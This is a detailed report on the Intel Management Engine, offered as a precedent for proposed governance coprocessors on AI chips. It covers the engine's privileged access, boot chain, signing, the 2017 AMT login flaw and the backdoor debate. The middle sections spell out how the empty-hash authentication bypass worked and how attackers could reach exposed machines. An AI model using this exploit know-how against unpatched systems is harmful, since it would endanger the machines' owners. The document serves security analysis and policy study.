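# The Intel Management Engine as a precedent for governance coprocessors on AI chips

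## What the Management Engine is and what it can reach

The Intel Management Engine (ME) is a small computer inside the chipset of nearly every machine built around an Intel processor since 2008. It has its own processor, memory and operating system, and it executes only code that Intel has signed. It runs whenever the machine has power, even when the machine is switched off. On business machines it also hosts Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's technicians repair a machine over the network when its operating system will not start.

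The history of the ME can help show what happens when every machine carries a privileged processor that its owner can neither inspect nor remove. This matters again because of proposals to put something similar on the chips that train and run AI models. In this report, a governance coprocessor is a proposed privileged processor on or beside an AI chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use under rules the chip's owner cannot change alone. It might estimate where the chip is, or disable it on instructions from someone other than the owner.

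### Hardware, signatures and the boot ROM

The ME sits in the chipset, a chip beside the main processor that carries traffic between the processor and most devices. Intel calls this chip the Platform Controller Hub (PCH). Rutkowska (2015), in *Intel x86 considered harmful*, treats the ME as part of the processor because Intel had by then begun to ship both chips in a single package. Rutkowska started Qubes OS, an operating system designed to isolate its components from one another, and her paper was an early, hostile survey of the ME from outside Intel.

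The ME runs on modest hardware, a 32-bit processor based on the old Intel 486 with between 512 and 1,920 kilobytes of private memory. The fullest description by Intel's own engineers is *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022). The complete firmware (the built-in software) does not fit in the private memory, so the ME reserves a region of the machine's main memory and moves code and data there. It encrypts them because Intel's design treats everything outside the engine as untrusted. The permanent copy of the firmware is on a flash chip on the motherboard, next to the BIOS, the code that starts the main processor.

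An owner with an ordinary flash programmer can rewrite the flash chip that stores the ME's firmware, but the signature check prevents the owner from running different software on the ME. The ME runs only signed firmware, which is code that carries the manufacturer's valid digital signature. Intel signs each release with a private key kept in a secured facility. The matching public key comes with the firmware, and a hash of that key, a short fingerprint, is stored permanently in the ME's silicon. At start-up the ME checks the public key against the hash, then uses the key to verify the signature. Intel changes the signing key with every major generation.

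A valid signature shows that the code came from Intel and that nobody has altered it since. Signed code can still have flaws, and an old, flawed release still has a valid signature after Intel publishes a newer one.

The boot ROM performs the first check. It is the first code a processor runs, and it is fixed in the silicon, so it cannot be replaced after manufacture. Intel security researchers Hasarfaty and Moyal (2019) state in their conference talk *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine* that the ME's boot ROM cannot be patched once Intel has finalised the hardware. This prevents attackers from changing it, but also prevents Intel from fixing mistakes in it.

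Intel's engineers call the boot ROM the root of trust for the ME's firmware, and the ME the root of trust for the platform. A root of trust is the component whose correctness every later security check on a machine depends on. Rutkowska points out that a trusted component is, by definition, one that can destroy the security of the whole system if it is buggy or backdoored. Calling a part a root of trust therefore means that the system's security depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

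The firmware was also hard to inspect because Intel compresses much of it with a Huffman code, which replaces common patterns with short strings of bits according to a table, and the table was not in the file. Without the table, the compressed code on the flash chip was unreadable even if it was not encrypted. Rutkowska listed this as one of four obstacles to an audit. The others were the lack of documentation, the firmware's use on some machines of functions stored only in the boot ROM, and outsiders' inability to read that ROM.

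In 2015 Intel redesigned the engine and, as a side effect, made it easier to study. Earlier versions used an ARC core, an embedded processor whose instruction set few analysts knew, and ran ThreadX, a compact operating system for embedded devices. With ME 11, introduced with Skylake processors, Intel switched to a small x86 core and a modified version of MINIX, a Unix-like system originally written for teaching. PC programs also use the x86 instruction set, so analysts could now use their existing PC software tools to study the ME. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a 2017 article from the security firm Positive Technologies, gives this as one reason for the growing interest in the engine. The firm's researchers still had to reconstruct the Huffman tables used to decompress the firmware, and they then published a tool for unpacking it.

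Specialists have been able to read the ME 11 modules on the flash chip since 2017, so it is not entirely true that the Management Engine cannot be inspected. They had no access to the boot ROM at that point and inferred its behaviour from pre-release firmware that appeared to contain a copy. Ordinary owners were no more able to inspect the engine than before.

### What the ME can reach, and what can reach the ME

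Positive Technologies' researchers say the ME has access to almost all data on the computer because it sits in the chipset, which carries almost all communication between the processor and external devices. They say anyone able to run their own code on the ME could compromise the machine completely. Rutkowska says the ME can read or write any part of the host's memory, and that even VT-d, the Intel feature an operating system uses to confine a device to its assigned memory, does not constrain it. *Last barrier destroyed*, a later Positive Technologies article that calls the ME's security architecture highly reliable, also says the ME has unrestricted access to memory.

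Gehler and colleagues, by contrast, write that the engine can access "a limited number of interfaces", and give the wired and wireless network as examples. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Intel's engineers are describing the connections the firmware needs for its intended work, while the outside researchers are asking what the hardware would allow if somebody else's code ran on it. The outsiders' question matters more for security, since an attacker has no reason to keep to the intended work. Intel's own list of AMT functions also implies broad access, since a remote technician can watch the display, use the keyboard and mouse, and attach a remote disk image as though it were a local USB drive.

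The host has only a few ways to communicate with the ME. Host software exchanges messages with the ME through the Host-Embedded Communication Interface (HECI), which consists of two circular buffers, one for each direction. The BIOS uses HECI during start-up, the operating system uses it through a driver, and firmware updates also arrive through it. HECI has no security measures of its own, so each ME program that accepts messages must protect itself.

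Network packets meant for the ME leave the ordinary stream before they reach the operating system, so a firewall running on the host cannot filter them. Drivers inside the ME pass them to AMT. Another way in is JTAG, a debugging interface that lets engineers halt a chip and examine its contents. Intel designed the ME to erase its secrets before that interface opens. The flash chip is also a way in, because the ME reads both its code and its configuration files from there.

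Security researchers call the ME's position "ring -3". Rings are the privilege levels of an x86 processor, with applications in ring 3 and the core of the operating system in ring 0. Researchers later added ring -1 for a hypervisor, which runs whole operating systems as its guests, and ring -2 for System Management Mode (SMM), a mode of the main processor that runs BIOS code hidden from the operating system. The security firm Invisible Things Lab demonstrated a hidden malicious program in the ME on an older chipset, and called it ring -3 because the ME keeps working while the rest of the machine sleeps. The number is a nickname for the ME's power over the host, but the ME's own processor has an ordinary ring 0 and ring 3.

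In 2015, Rutkowska compared the ME with SMM. SMM code stops when the machine shuts down, a suitable hypervisor can in theory confine it, and an analyst can copy it from the flash chip and study it. In her view, none of this was true of the ME. She also described a hypothetical malicious program in the ME that might scan memory for patterns resembling encryption keys and store what it found, but she reported no such program in circulation.

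### What depends on it

An owner who distrusts the ME would find it very hard to do without, because Intel has given it work that the rest of the machine needs. Hasarfaty and Moyal sort this work into "chassis" (their word for start-up and low-level hardware duties), security and manageability.

Users cannot avoid depending on the ME at start-up, because it configures the chipset's clocks and loads firmware into other controllers. These include the power-management controller, which must receive its patch before the system can boot. Positive Technologies' researchers concluded that any machine with a chipset of the ME 11 generation or later is physically unable to start without valid ME firmware. Switching to AMD does little to avoid this kind of dependency, because its processors contain a comparable part, the AMD Secure Processor.

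Several security features rest on the engine as well:

- Boot Guard checks that the BIOS is the one the PC's manufacturer signed. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its own key into fuses on the chip, which nobody can reset.
- Platform Trust Technology (PTT) is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, implemented in the ME's firmware. A TPM guards the keys for disk encryption and can report to a remote party which software started on the machine.
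- The Protected Audio-Video Path handles films and music under copy protection, so that the owner's own software never gets a copyable version.

Protected video is the closest of these to what a governance coprocessor would do, because the ME enforces someone else's rules on the owner's machine. It also allows remote sanctions. The ME holds keys that it uses to prove to a remote server that it is genuine. Gehler and colleagues explain that after a serious flaw, Intel can revoke the old keys, and content providers can then stop streaming to machines that have not installed the update.

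Rutkowska objected to this accumulation of duties itself. She thought Intel planned to move all sensitive computing into the ME because it believed it could secure a closed system better than others could secure open ones. Windows and Linux would then manage application windows and devices while the real processing happened out of view. Her forecast that the ME would gain more applications was reasonable on the evidence she had, but her stronger claim has not come true, because PC operating systems still do most of their users' sensitive work.

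### AMT, and the difference between enabled and provisioned

AMT was the first application to run on the ME, and people often confuse the two. All the machines discussed here have an ME, but AMT comes only with certain business models that Intel sells under its vPro brand. Gehler and colleagues note that Intel does not support AMT on consumer models, low-power Atom platforms or servers.

A machine can also have AMT without using it. AMT is enabled when the machine supports it and nobody has turned it off. It is provisioned once somebody has set it up with a password, and from then on it listens on the network. An administrator can provision a machine by hand, from a USB stick, through software on the machine or remotely with a certificate, and a PC manufacturer can do it before delivery. The distinction mattered in May 2017, when a flaw in the AMT login exposed provisioned machines to anyone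 who could reach them over the network.

AMT lets administrators repair and manage PCs remotely. If an update leaves a thousand office PCs unable to start, someone has to visit each one unless they have AMT. With AMT, a technician can switch a PC on over the network, watch it start, change BIOS settings, boot it from a disk image stored elsewhere on the network and reinstall the system. AMT can also wake machines at night for maintenance, list their hardware, keep an event log that survives a crash, and cut a suspect PC off from the network. Laptops outside the office can open a connection back to the company's management server. In its yearly platform security report, Intel (2026) promotes remote control of keyboard, video and mouse as a primary recovery tool after Windows crashes.

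All this works because AMT does not depend on the operating system or on anyone at the keyboard. Critics worry about this independence, but Intel could not remove it without making AMT useless in the cases where administrators need it most.

### How the ME starts

The ME starts before the main processor and then starts that processor. Each stage of the startup checks the next, so whoever controls one stage controls those that follow. This order matters for almost everything researchers later did to the engine. In ME 11 the sequence is as follows.

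1. The boot ROM prepares the ME's hardware and derives its encryption keys from a secret in the chip's fuses, which it then locks against further reading. It loads the next stage from the flash chip and verifies Intel's signature.
2. That next stage is the ROM Boot Extension (RBE), a small loader. It does work that could have gone into the boot ROM, except that Intel can update it. The RBE compares the kernel, a system library and the BUP module with their expected checksums, then passes control to the kernel.
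3. The kernel is the core of the MINIX-based operating system and runs in the ME's ring 0. It keeps programs apart from one another and controls their access to hardware. It launches only one process itself, which is BUP.
4. BUP, short for "bring-up", initialises the platform and starts the main processor. It reads its configuration, sets up the clocks and Boot Guard, and waits for the power-management controller to confirm that the main processor is running. Then it waits for a message over HECI that the BIOS has prepared the main memory.
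5. The remaining modules follow. BUP starts the essential ones from a signed list, and if one of them fails, the machine does not start. The last on the list is a load manager, which starts everything else and simply moves on when a module fails.

The undocumented HAP bit takes effect between the fourth and fifth steps, so the main processor runs but most of the engine never starts.

Gehler and colleagues acknowledge that before version 12, an attacker who ran code in BUP could create new processes with any privileges and reach secrets in the ME's file system. Starting with version 12, Intel removed BUP's permission to create processes and its access to the main keys. Researchers who ran unsigned code inside the engine in November 2017 were working on the older design.

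### The part in 2026

Intel now calls the ME the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), and the corresponding firmware for servers is Server Platform Services. Besides authenticating firmware at boot, the engine runs a TPM, protected video and remote management, according to the 2022 paper by Intel's engineers. Intel understates this range in its 2026 report, which describes CSME and Server Platform Services as security engines "purpose-built to authenticate firmware during boot up", in contrast to AMD's part, which has more tasks. Elsewhere in the same report, Intel advertises the TPM and remote control. Parts of the report are labeled "Intended for Sales Enablement", and it gives little detail on how the engine is built.

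The 2022 paper remains the better guide to that, though it stops at version 16, from the Alder Lake generation. That version still had a 486-type core, a MINIX-based system and an unpatchable boot ROM. Intel had added mostly protections against intruders: hardware checks that make it harder to divert a running program, random memory placement for network-facing programs, and sensors for attacks that disturb the chip's voltage or clock. Intel had not changed the signing arrangement and still decided what ran on the engine.

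Newer Intel chips can also contain the Partner Security Engine, a security processor built to meet the requirements of Microsoft's Pluton security design. It has its own immutable boot ROM and firmware. Intel says it plays no part in controlling how the chip as a whole starts, so it is a second closed processor alongside the Management Engine, not a replacement for it.

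## The AMT login flaw of May 2017

On 1 May 2017, Intel announced that an attacker on the network could take control of AMT on business machines without knowing the password. Intel (2017) rated the flaw, CVE-2017-5689, 9.8 out of 10 for severity in its advisory INTEL-SA-00075. The mistake was Intel's own, so the faulty code carried a valid Intel signature on every machine.

Maksim Malyutin of the security firm Embedi had found the flaw in mid-February while studying the ME's network services. Embedi's *Silent Bob is Silent* recounts the search. Intel's manual mentioned a default account called "admin" that always logs in by the same method, so the researchers decided to examine that method. They loaded the firmware into a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, and searched for words that the login method uses in its messages. This led them to a single function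 in ME version 9.0.30.1482.

Embedi's researchers had some help from earlier work. The firm's paper for the Black Hat security conference, *Intel AMT vulnerability. Life after CVE-2017-5689*, notes that outsiders had already reconstructed the decompression tables for ME versions 6 to 10. Embedi reported the flaw to Intel on 3 March, according to the news site Threatpost.

### How the login failed

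AMT includes a small web server that administrators reach through an ordinary browser. They log in to the admin account by digest authentication, a standard way to prove that one knows a password without sending it.

1. The browser requests a page. AMT refuses and sends back a challenge, a string of characters meant for this login only.
2. The browser combines the password with the user name, the challenge and some details of the request, and computes a hash of the result. It sends the hash as its answer. The hash has 32 hexadecimal characters, each of them a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f.
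3. AMT computes the correct answer for itself and compares it with the one it received. If they match, the user must know the password.

The mistake was in the third step. AMT compared the answers with strncmp, a standard function in the C programming language that compares two pieces of text up to a given number of characters. That number should have been the length of AMT's own answer, which is always 32. Intel's code instead used the length of the browser's answer, so whoever was logging in controlled how many characters AMT checked.

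AMT lets in an intruder who sends n characters if they match the first n characters of the correct answer. Someone without the password can only guess, and each guessed character has one chance in sixteen of being right, so the answer passes with probability 16⁻ⁿ. That is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for a full answer of 32 characters, 1 in 256 for two characters and 1 in 16 for one. An empty answer passes with probability 16⁰, or 1, because strncmp finds no difference when there are no characters to compare.

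Embedi showed this with a normal browser and a small proxy that blanked out the answer before it reached AMT. The researchers got in even though the password they typed was shorter than the eight characters AMT requires and so could not have been right.

Intel did not publish these details on 1 May, and it asked Embedi to withhold them too. The security firm Tenable worked them out within three days and described how in *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability* (2017). Its researchers set up AMT on a Dell computer and started from Embedi's public remark that the flaw was a logical one. They had once reported a similar mistake in another product, so they tried sending only part of the correct hash, and AMT let them in. They still got in when they cut the hash to one digit and then to nothing. Tenable asked Intel on 3 May whether this was the same flaw. Intel confirmed the next day that it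 was and asked Tenable to wait until noon Pacific time before publishing.

According to the network security company F5, Tatu Ylönen, who created the SSH protocol for secure remote login, argued that outsiders would have found the mistake much earlier if Intel had published AMT's source code. Nobody can test that claim, but the error is in a single line that a reviewer could have understood at a glance.

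### What an intruder gained

The intruder gained administrator access to AMT and could do everything a company's technician could do with it, including controlling the screen and keyboard, choosing the boot image, and switching the computer on or off.

In *Intel's remote AMT vulnerablity*, Linux developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59, 2017) explained that an intruder could restart the machine into another operating system and read the disk unless the owner had encrypted it. Encryption made the theft harder, but on a Linux machine the intruder could still alter the unsigned start-up files to save a copy of the passphrase, wait for the owner to type it, and then restart the machine to collect it. Keeping the encryption key in a TPM would have blocked this.

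The flaw did not give access to the ME itself, since an AMT login does not let anyone run code there. Garrett saw no sign that the flaw allowed code execution in the engine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded to the episode by demanding a way to disable the ME, but acknowledged that intruders could not read the computer's memory directly and had to work through the screen or a boot image.

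Some early coverage confused the powers of a stolen AMT login with those of the ME as a whole. SemiAccurate's *Remote security exploit in all 2008+ Intel platforms* (2017), a hardware news post published shortly before Intel's advisory, warned that attackers could read and write any memory in the machine without being logged. A stolen AMT login does not give an attacker that access. Embedi's chief technology officer, Dmitry Evdokimov, also told Threatpost that an intruder using AMT's features could not easily hide from the person at the screen. That is a weak safeguard, because AMT was designed partly to wake office machines at night, when there is often nobody at the screen.

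### Which machines were open to attack

The remote attack worked only if someone had provisioned AMT on the machine and the intruder could reach AMT's network port. According to F5, the machine also needed a compatible processor, chipset and network interface, and firmware that contained AMT. Garrett said hackers could not take over every Intel system built since 2008, because most did not ship with AMT and most of those that did had it turned off.

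An attacker could also exploit the flaw locally, through the Local Manageability Service (LMS), a Windows program that passes messages from software on the machine to AMT. Intel scored this route at 8.4. If nobody had provisioned AMT, a user without administrator rights could use this route to provision AMT with their own settings and so take over the machine. EFF first described the local route as a second bug and corrected itself after Intel explained that both routes came from the same mistake.

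Garrett at first considered the local route a minor concern because only an administrator can install the necessary drivers, but computer makers often installed them at the factory. Richard Porter, a volunteer analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, found LMS listening on his own laptop, even though nobody managed the machine through AMT. Porter (2017), in *Do you have Intel AMT?*, concluded that he was open to local attack. HD Moore, a security researcher at Atredis Partners, told Ars Technica that LMS, when running, also exposed AMT to the network through the operating system's address.

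A week after the announcement, Garrett reported that the risk on wireless networks was worse than he had thought. AMT uses Wi-Fi only if an administrator enables it. Intel's Windows driver then passes packets to AMT without sending them through the Windows firewall, even if LMS has been removed. An unpatched laptop set up this way was open to anyone on the same café or airport network, unless the network blocked its users' devices from connecting to each other. A commenter who identified himself as an Intel employee replied to Garrett in 2019 that AMT closes its ports outside the company network if the administrator has specified a home domain.

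Intel excluded consumer PCs from its advisory, as well as servers that run its separate server firmware. But some machines sold without AMT had the same ME firmware as machines sold with it, and Embedi wrote a program that turned AMT on by sending setup commands through HECI. The program worked on two Gigabyte motherboards that did not officially support AMT. It set a random password that nobody knew, but the login flaw let an attacker log in without it. The program needed its own kernel driver, which normally takes administrator rights to install, and it worked only on chipsets older than the ME 11 generation. Intel's statement was therefore right about consumer machines as sold, but an attacker who already controlled one could sometimes make it vulnerable by turning AMT on.

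Accounts also differ on how far back the problem goes. Intel lists firmware versions 6.x to 11.6 as affected and says earlier and later versions are safe. SemiAccurate dated the flaw to 2008, when Intel introduced its Nehalem processors. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, repeated this in its bulletin *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service*. Porter dated it to 2007. Evdokimov said in eWeek's *Intel Warns of Active Management Technology Vulnerability* (2017) that only systems made since 2010 had the flaw.

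The confusion probably comes from Intel's table matching firmware versions to processor generations. It puts version 6 beside the first Core generation, and readers who looked up when that generation began found 2007 or 2008. But the firmware belongs to the chipset, and Embedi dates the first chipsets with ME 6 to 2010. SemiAccurate also names 6.0 as the earliest affected version, so its earlier date is hard to defend. The flaw was probably about seven years old when Malyutin found it. SemiAccurate also claims to have known of it for more than five years, but this can't be checked because the site never published what it had found.

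### Counting the exposed machines

Most of the public counts came from Shodan, a search engine that continually probes internet addresses and records which ports respond. Embedi found 6,378 addresses with AMT on 2 May. F5 searched Shodan for port 16992, got about 33,000 results, and reported that most appeared to come from AMT. In November the security firm Rapid7 scanned the same port itself and found just under 6,000 devices, according to its *INTEL-SA-00086 vulnerabilities* (2017). Trend Micro, another security company, still found over 5,000 on Shodan some time after the announcement.

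F5's figure is about five times the others, and its description of the search does not explain why. F5 also called all 33,000 hosts vulnerable, but an open port shows only that AMT is listening. The machine may have the fix, or it may be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers put online to attract attackers. So these figures overstate the number of vulnerable machines on the open internet.

The scan counts also leave out most of the machines at risk. Companies generally keep AMT behind a firewall, where an internet scan cannot detect it but an intruder already inside the network can. The Register's *Red alert! Intel patches remote execution hole that's been hidden in biz* (2017) made the same point about malware inside a firewalled network. Although the counts are a fair guide to how many organisations a stranger could attack directly, they are a poor guide to how far an intruder could spread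 after getting in some other way.

Somebody seems to have been looking for computers with AMT before the announcement. Porter's colleagues saw scans of port 16992 increase from early April, and F5 pointed to a spike in activity on the neighbouring port from March. Embedi had told Intel about the flaw at the beginning of March, so the scans may have followed a leak or may have been harmless research. Evdokimov said it might be a coincidence. SemiAccurate strongly suspected that attackers were already using the flaw, but gave no example of an attack.

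### From Intel's fix to the owner's machine

Intel could not deliver the fix directly to owners. Intel corrects and signs ME firmware, but each computer maker then packages it in an update for its own models, and the owner has to find and install that update. On 25 April, six days before the public announcement, Intel gave the makers new firmware for every affected version, back to machines about seven years old. Intel's advisory linked to the makers' own pages as they appeared, and Intel was still adding links on 6 June.

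Observers expected the second step to fail often. SemiAccurate noted that most makers stop issuing updates when the warranty ends, usually after one to three years, and guessed that fewer than half of the affected machines would get a fix. It had no data to support the guess, but its reasoning was sound, and The Register and Garrett expected much the same. Malyutin's discovery earned a nomination at the Pwnie Awards, the security community's yearly prizes. *The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Best Server-Side Bug* (2017) also predicted that some makers would never deliver the patch.

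Owners of affected Siemens industrial equipment had to wait for Siemens to supply a fix, which added another step to the patching process. NVD's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists more than thirty of these products, including control-room computers and engineers' field laptops.

Even when an update existed, many owners would not have known about it. Garrett noted that makers rarely flag firmware updates as urgent for security and that Windows Update does not generally deliver them. He thought owners should be able to pay someone else to build repaired firmware once the maker has lost interest, but the ME's signature check prevents this.

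Owners without an update could follow Intel's mitigation guide by turning AMT off and disabling or removing LMS. SemiAccurate estimated that a company could do this across its whole fleet with a few commands. Turning AMT back on after the fix would require visiting every machine in person, which AMT is meant to make unnecessary. EFF added that finding AMT switched off was weak evidence that a machine had not been compromised, since an intruder might have disabled it afterward.

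Embedi also tried a downgrade attack, which reinstalls an old, validly signed firmware version to exploit a flaw that has since been fixed. The firm tried to replace 11.0.25.3001, one of the repaired versions, with the older 11.0.24.1000. It reports that the downgrade fails if Intel has raised the firmware's security version number, a counter that marks older releases as out of date.

The number of machines that never got the fix is unknown. Even in 2017, it was difficult to tell remotely whether a machine had been fixed. Intel marks repaired firmware with a build number beginning with 3, but Porter's laptop reported only "9.0.22" over the network, without the build number. Rapid7 (2017) had trouble reading the exact version remotely and soon switched to testing for the flaw itself. By 10 May it had added a scanner to Metasploit, a free security testing toolkit that attackers can also use.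 Intel has since ended support for AMT firmware up to version 10, which covers the first five generations of affected machines.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 28 January 2022, almost five years after the announcement. The catalogue includes only flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. Its description of this flaw, reproduced in Cyber Trackr's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT), Small Business Technology (SBT), and Standard Manageability*, is one general sentence that names no attacker, victim or date, so it does not show whether the scans of spring 2017 led to attacks. CISA gave federal agencies until 28 July 2022 to apply the vendor's update, but they could not do so on machines whose makers had never issued one.

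## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection and the word “backdoor”

On 8 May 2017, a week after Intel announced the AMT login flaw, Erica Portnoy and Peter Eckersley of EFF called on the company to give owners a way to disable the ME. Owners could turn off AMT, but the rest of the engine kept running. The post is about unintended flaws, though people often cite it as an accusation that Intel built a backdoor.

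### The argument and the four demands

Portnoy and Eckersley hold that the ME will always have vulnerabilities, however hard Intel looks for them. People defending a network can usually watch a flawed program, read its logs and remove it, but the ME is hidden from the operating system and keeps no reliable logs. It also runs only modules that Intel has signed, so the computer's owner cannot replace a faulty one. Portnoy and Eckersley conclude that owners must be able to inspect the ME and switch it off. Until then, they doubt that Intel processors are suitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure.

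EFF also argued that owners should decide what runs on hardware they have bought, and it complained of a copy-protection module that reportedly works against the user's interests. This objection would stand even if the firmware had no flaws. It would also apply to a flawless governance coprocessor, since such a part exists to restrict its owner.

The post made four demands of Intel:

1. Document the modules installed on each version of the ME, including their interfaces and the HECI commands that list them.
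2. Give customers a way to audit the ME's code for vulnerabilities.
3. Provide a supported way to disable the ME or, if that is impossible, a minimal firmware image that the community can audit.
4. Where owners need the ME for a feature such as Boot Guard, offer an auditable image that does that job and nothing else, or let owners choose which modules to install.

Intel could have met all four without letting unsigned code run on the engine. It could have signed a small image and published its source, or signed the modules separately so owners could leave some out.

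On 12 May, EFF added two corrections at Intel's request, one about the local attack on AMT and one about the location of the ME, which is in the chipset, not on the processor die. EFF said that neither affected its conclusions, and it was right, because its argument depends on the engine's privileges and secrecy.

EFF overstated one point when it called an audit impossible because the code is secret. In *Intel ME*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2017, hobbyist reverse engineers Skochinsky and Corna replied that anyone can get the firmware from the flash chip or an update and then work out how to read it. Analysts had found the publicly known bugs this way or by studying documents and network traffic, all without source code. The two speakers even preferred the binary to source code because the binary is what the hardware executes. They admitted that analyzing it takes a lot of time.

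### Backdoors and vulnerabilities

Early in 2017, Georg Greve told FOSDEM, a conference for free-software developers, that the second processor in Intel machines could do harm if it were treacherous or buggy. Two days after Intel's announcement, Yates (2017) wrote in *Intel's zero-day problem* that the warning about bugs had come true.

Greve's two adjectives correspond to the difference between a backdoor, which is a deliberate hidden means of access, and a vulnerability, which is an unintended flaw. Either may give an intruder the same powers, and the code may look the same too. The AMT login flaw, for example, came from using the wrong length in a comparison. A programmer could do that by accident, or do it deliberately and later call it a mistake, and the code alone would not show which. Nothing suggests that anyone at Intel did it deliberately.

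Intent matters because it determines whether owners can trust an update. If a flaw was a mistake, the company wants to correct it, and owners who install the correction are safe from that flaw. But a company that has planted a backdoor can close it after someone finds it and open another in the same update, which would carry a valid signature just as an honest correction would.

Whether the access is hidden also matters. Intel once sold an anti-theft service that let the ME lock a stolen laptop when it received a "poison pill", a message signed by Intel. From ME 7.0, the message could arrive through a 3G modem connected directly to the chipset. According to Skochinsky and Corna, this worked only if the owner had enrolled the laptop and had an active subscription. It was a kill switch, but Intel advertised it and owners chose it, so it was not a backdoor. Intel removed the feature from the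 firmware in ME 10 and closed the service in 2015. In 2017, EFF still listed location tracking and remote wiping among the engine's modules.

### Who called the ME a backdoor

The headline of EFF's post calls the ME a "security hazard", and the post never uses the word "backdoor". *The (Not So) Scary Truth Behind Intel ME*, a post on the privacy blog The New Oil, points out that Wikipedia attributes the backdoor accusation to both EFF and the developer Damien Zammit, and that neither made it.

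Zammit works on coreboot, a free replacement for the BIOS, and published his article on Boing Boing in June 2016. The New Oil found that he used the word "backdoor" only once, to say that researchers could not search closed code for possible backdoors. His main worry was close to EFF's. He predicted that somebody would eventually break into the ME and that the resulting rootkits, or hidden malicious programs, would be almost impossible to detect or remove. *Intel's x86 CPU-in-a-CPU and Its Security Risks* (DrQ, 2016), a mailing-list post, quotes his conclusion that nobody can trust the ME's code because it is proprietary.

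Zammit warned that outsiders could not rule out a backdoor, but Softpedia's *Intel x86 CPUs Come with a Secret Backdoor That Nobody Can Touch* reported the warning under a headline that presented the backdoor as fact. HotHardware's *Intel Processor Management Engine Could Be Susceptible To Undetectable Rootkit Attacks* was more careful and noted that Zammit's article made many assumptions that were hard to verify.

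The developers of Libreboot, a project that distributes free boot firmware based on coreboot, did make the accusation. The project's current list of questions and answers calls the ME and its applications "a backdoor with total access to and control over" the PC. Libreboot gives these grounds:

- The ME can reach the computer's memory and has its own connection to the network.
- AMT has had known vulnerabilities.
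- The engine can draw a PIN pad on the screen without the operating system detecting it.
- Nobody except Intel can replace the firmware.

All of this concerns what the ME can do and who controls it, and does not show that Intel built in secret access for itself or anyone else. An undated copy of Libreboot's *Frequently Asked Questions* on another site goes further. It calls the ME a remote backdoor that gives Intel access to the computer and says Intel has publicly admitted this, but quotes no admission. The current FAQ limits the charge to machines with the full firmware, especially those with AMT, and accepts that stripping the firmware down is believed to minimise the risk. Libreboot's founder owns a company that sells computers with the project's firmware installed, so she has a commercial interest in the matter, though this does not make her technical description wrong.

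Some of that description is disputed. Libreboot says the ME can record every keystroke and capture the screen. Skochinsky and Corna agreed that it can read and write the host's memory, but thought it had no direct access to most other hardware or to the memory that holds the screen image. They also listed memory protected by SMM or VT-d as inaccessible to it, but Rutkowska had written that VT-d does not constrain the engine. They warned that their conclusions might be wrong. More than ten years after Intel introduced the ME, outsiders still disagreed about its ordinary powers, so claims about secret ones were very hard to test.

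### Rutkowska's harder cases

Rutkowska made a more careful case than Libreboot in 2015 because she distinguished what the ME could do from what anyone knew it was doing. She feared that Intel would move sensitive work into the engine. If the ME encrypted users' email, she asked, could they tell whether it kept a copy of the key for the police, or whether the random numbers used to make the key were really random? She did not accuse Intel of keeping keys or rigging the numbers. She complained that these questions would be much harder to answer for the ME than for Windows, which is also proprietary but far easier to reverse-engineer.

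Her hypothetical key-stealing rootkit would target particular people. It might do nothing until it received a trigger, such as a special Wi-Fi packet or a sequence of bytes that reached memory when the victim opened a certain web page. Someone who intercepted a laptop during delivery could also trigger it with a USB stick. While waiting, the rootkit would send nothing over the network for an investigator to record. Clean traffic is therefore good evidence that the ME is not constantly reporting to someone, but poor evidence that it contains no backdoor.

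Rutkowska thought the ME was a better place for a backdoor than the main processor, partly because the manufacturer could more easily deny it. A typical processor has no permanent storage for recording which secret triggers it has already accepted, so investigators who caught malware using a trigger could use it again to show that the backdoor was real. The ME can write to the flash chip, so it could in principle accept each trigger only once.

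Her hardest case for auditors involves Boot Guard, which runs a small Intel-signed module before the BIOS. Intel could ship a harmless module to everyone and give the signing key to an intelligence agency. The agency could then sign a malicious version and install it only on its target's laptop. Researchers could examine every copy they could buy and find nothing wrong. Publishing the source code would not help either, because it would be the code for the harmless version.

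EFF's demands would do little against such an attack. An audit can find mistakes in the firmware that everybody has, which is mainly what EFF wanted. To rule out a backdoor as well, owners would need to know that their own machines run the firmware the auditors examined and that the boot ROM contains no hidden instructions. Rutkowska wrote that outsiders did not and could not know what that ROM contained.

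### Intel's defence of the design

Intel has denied putting backdoors into its products and called its critics misinformed. The denial alone is weak evidence, since a company that had secretly agreed to install a backdoor would say the same. Intel's reasons for designing the ME as it did are more useful, because outsiders can check them.

Intel treats an unauthorised way of disabling the ME as a vulnerability, partly because other security features depend on the engine. Switching off the ME can also switch off the firmware TPM, and it stops protected video from playing. Malware that disabled the ME could therefore take these features away from the owner.

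The seriousness of this risk depends on where the switch is. Malware could change a setting that the operating system controls, but it could not move a jumper on the motherboard. An intruder with physical access could move the jumper, but such an intruder can already do a great deal. Intel's objection is therefore a good reason to keep the switch out of software's reach, but a weaker reason to offer no supported switch at all.

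The case for checking signatures is stronger. Skochinsky and Corna describe research rootkits from 2009 and 2013 that ran in the first generation of the ME. The rootkits got in through a bug in some older BIOSes that exposed the main memory reserved for the engine. An attacker had to infect the machine again after every restart, because the boot ROM rejected altered firmware on the flash chip. From ME 6 on, Intel also added a check that shut the machine down if the reserved memory changed. If the ME accepted firmware from anyone, an attacker who could write to the flash chip could make such a rootkit permanent.

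Libreboot replies that when Intel talks about security, "they mean their security, not yours." The remark comes from instructions for getting around Boot Guard. Intel is right that Boot Guard stops a thief from installing a different BIOS, but it also stops the owner, as Libreboot objects. A machine that also accepted a key chosen by its owner could tell them apart, but Intel does not offer this for the ME.

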